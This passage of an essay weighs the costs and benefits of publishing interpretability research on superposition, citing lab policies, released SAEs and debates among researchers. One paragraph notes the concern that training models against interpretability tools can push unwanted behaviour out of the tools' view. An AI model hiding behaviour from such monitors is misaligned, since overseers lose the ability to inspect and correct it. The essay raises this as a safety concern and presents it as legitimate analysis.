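An attempt to meet Bushnaq's standard of writing a model by hand gives a rough idea of how far the field still has to go. In July 2026 he and others publicly challenged readers to write the weights of a small one-layer network that memorizes random facts, without using gradient descent. Each fact assigns a label to a pair of tokens. Their own best attempt memorized about a tenth as many facts as a trained network of the same size, when both had to get 90 percent of them right.

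One of the challenge's organizers soon commented that AI agents had found solutions that seemed to match and sometimes slightly beat trained networks, but that the organizer wanted to check them before posting them. Even if the solutions pass those checks, memorizing random pairs is a much simpler task than writing GPT-2 by hand. The results would also concern how well training uses one particular architecture, whereas Bushnaq's warning was about better architectures.

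### Stated policies

Anthropic, which builds frontier models, said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It counts work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, and mechanistic interpretability as alignment science. A discovery about superposition that made training cheaper would belong in both categories, which call for opposite decisions about publication.

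Hobbhahn put differential publishing into practice as director of Apollo Research, a new organization that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior. Its policy (Apollo Research, 2023) set three levels of privacy: public, private (all employees and selected outsiders) and secret (selected individuals only). Every new project started as secret, and anyone who wanted to share it more widely had to justify the change. One of the two risks listed in the policy was that fundamental insights into how AI works might speed up progress without a proportional gain in safety.

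Apollo Research restated the policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). New projects still start at the strictest level. The newer version describes the danger more generally, as certain parties gaining access to the research, and no longer mentions fundamental insights.

Neither policy has a rule specific to superposition, and the field has no shared norm for it. In research on AI and biology, by contrast, Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes separate guidelines for each level of disclosure, and wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will not create hazards. Such guidelines are easier to write when experts can name the dangerous information, and nobody has yet identified a result about superposition that would clearly need protection.

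### What organizations have published

In practice, the main developers have published a great deal. Anthropic published its toy models of superposition, its results on SoLU, and its SAE study of Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI published a scaling law for SAEs on GPT-4 and its work on weight-sparse transformers, including techniques for running sparse models faster.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in a 2023 interview with *Time* that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. The company nevertheless released two large collections of SAEs for its Gemma models, in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers gave SAE work a lower priority in 2025 because the results were disappointing. Alibaba has released SAEs for its Qwen models, and the interpretability company Goodfire released them in January 2025 for two of Meta's Llama models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters.

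Apollo's policy did not stop it from publishing research on superposition either. While Bushnaq worked there, the interpretability team published a list of more than 45 project ideas, and Bushnaq and colleagues posted a theoretical study of how to compress many small neural networks into one. The study belongs in the riskier group by Hobbhahn and Chan's standard because it concerns how networks compute in general. Apollo may have judged the risk low after reviewing it. Bushnaq's group kept posting work on superposition through 2025.

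This record includes only what organizations chose to release. A company could have withheld a valuable finding about superposition without outsiders knowing. But if companies had treated the whole subject as dangerous, they probably would not have released so many tools and results.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, prominent researchers were asking for faster work on interpretability and saying less about secrecy. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published that April, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and increasingly capable models. He urged academics, independent researchers and rival companies to do more interpretability research, and wrote that speeding it up had "few meaningful downsides". He also said that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that need explanations for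 decisions, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves.

Researchers have also become more open about wanting to improve models. In 2023 Nanda said it would be sad if the field gave the highest status to making models better. Potts, by contrast, calls on researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

The company Goodfire says its mission is to build "safe and powerful AI" through understanding as well as scale. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* (July 2025) lists richer control over training and more efficient distillation (training one model to imitate another) among the things interpretability should make possible. In February 2026 the company set out a program called intentional design, which uses interpretability to guide what a model learns.

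Some people have moved in the same direction. According to a profile on the website of MATS, a research training program, Lee Sharkey worked on SAEs as a solution to superposition at the company Conjecture, co-founded Apollo Research and now leads a team at Goodfire. In May 2026, Goodfire published a method that splits a language model's weights into simpler parts, along with an explanation for general readers. Bushnaq posted a link to it.

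Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, has publicly stated the central idea of the optimistic view. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that every model is really a sparse mixture of experts, because only a small part of it matters at any one time. This probably gave competitors little help, since they were already building mixture-of-experts models. Explaining how to find those parts with little enough computation to make skipping the rest worthwhile would help them much more.

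Part of the safety debate has moved to the danger of training models against interpretability tools. In a February 2026 discussion titled *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a commenter argued that this pushes unwanted behavior into parts of the model that the tool cannot read. Keeping the tool secret from competitors would not prevent this, because the problem comes from the developer's own use of it.

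These changes do not show that earlier warnings were wrong, because no new evidence has established that a deep theory of superposition would be harmless. Amodei argues for speed because models are advancing quickly anyway, which makes the benefits of interpretability more urgent but doesn't remove the risk.

### What secrecy would cost

Secrecy would slow safety work, but how much depends on how interpretability progresses. If interpretability needs one great insight, a small group might find that insight in private. In a comment on Soares's post, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that interpretability is more like software or cars, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

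The history of SAEs looks more like this second picture. Researchers at several organizations were able to improve the method step by step because others had described their methods and released their results.

Secrecy would also leave more mistakes uncorrected. Outside checks overturned the apparent example of computation in superposition that Bhagat's group examined, and cast doubt on some of the circuits in weight-sparse transformers. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. A closed group could check its own work, but with fewer people, who might share the same assumptions.

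Newcomers would have the most trouble if interpretability results were shared only within a trusted network. Students outside the network could not read its results or show that they should be admitted. Amodei notes that newcomers can study much of interpretability without huge computing resources, which makes it a good subject for universities. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that academics will publish something anyway, and asked whether it would be better for them to publish on interpretability or on capabilities.

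### What openness could cost

The danger of publishing comes mostly from rare, large discoveries. Suppose the effective computation behind the best models grows fourfold a year. If a discovery then doubled training efficiency, developers would reach each new level of ability six months sooner. With a tenfold gain, the size Hobbhahn and Chan imagined, they would reach it about 20 months sooner. But if others would have made the same discovery a year later, publishing it would save developers at most a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why the likelihood of independent discovery matters as much as the size of the gain.

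A long run of harmless publications gives limited reassurance about such a discovery. A commenter on Soares's post, recalling a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, suggested that researchers might turn to interpretability for ideas as models grow, because testing changes by trial and error gets more expensive.

James Payor, another participant in the debate, thought people overestimated the benefits of publishing compared with sharing work locally. In the same exchange, a commenter praised Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful", partly because it had inspired work such as Hyena. The commenter suggested invited workshops as a safer way to recruit researchers. Nanda argues that public work can draw many capable people into the field, most of whom a workshop would never have invited.

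Secrecy does not necessarily prevent capability gains, either. If a company that builds frontier models finds a more efficient architecture and keeps it private, competitors would progress more slowly, but the company could still use it. Soares's proposal deals with this by having members promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. A company that sells models would find such a promise costly to keep, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

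Commercial motives make it harder to tell why a company has withheld research, since it might delay a paper because the work is dangerous, commercially valuable, or both. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (March 2026) discusses how Goodfire intends to balance business growth against its public mission when deciding what to publish and when.

For most research on superposition published so far, secrecy seems likely to do more harm than publication. Many results are about small models or particular SAEs, and outside checks have repeatedly changed what researchers believe about them. There is a much stronger reason to show a draft to a few trusted people before publishing if it describes a specific design that draws on the theory, clearly reduces training computation in large models, and is unlike anything engineers are already trying. Those readers could help check whether the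 gain is real, and the delay would be short if it wasn't.
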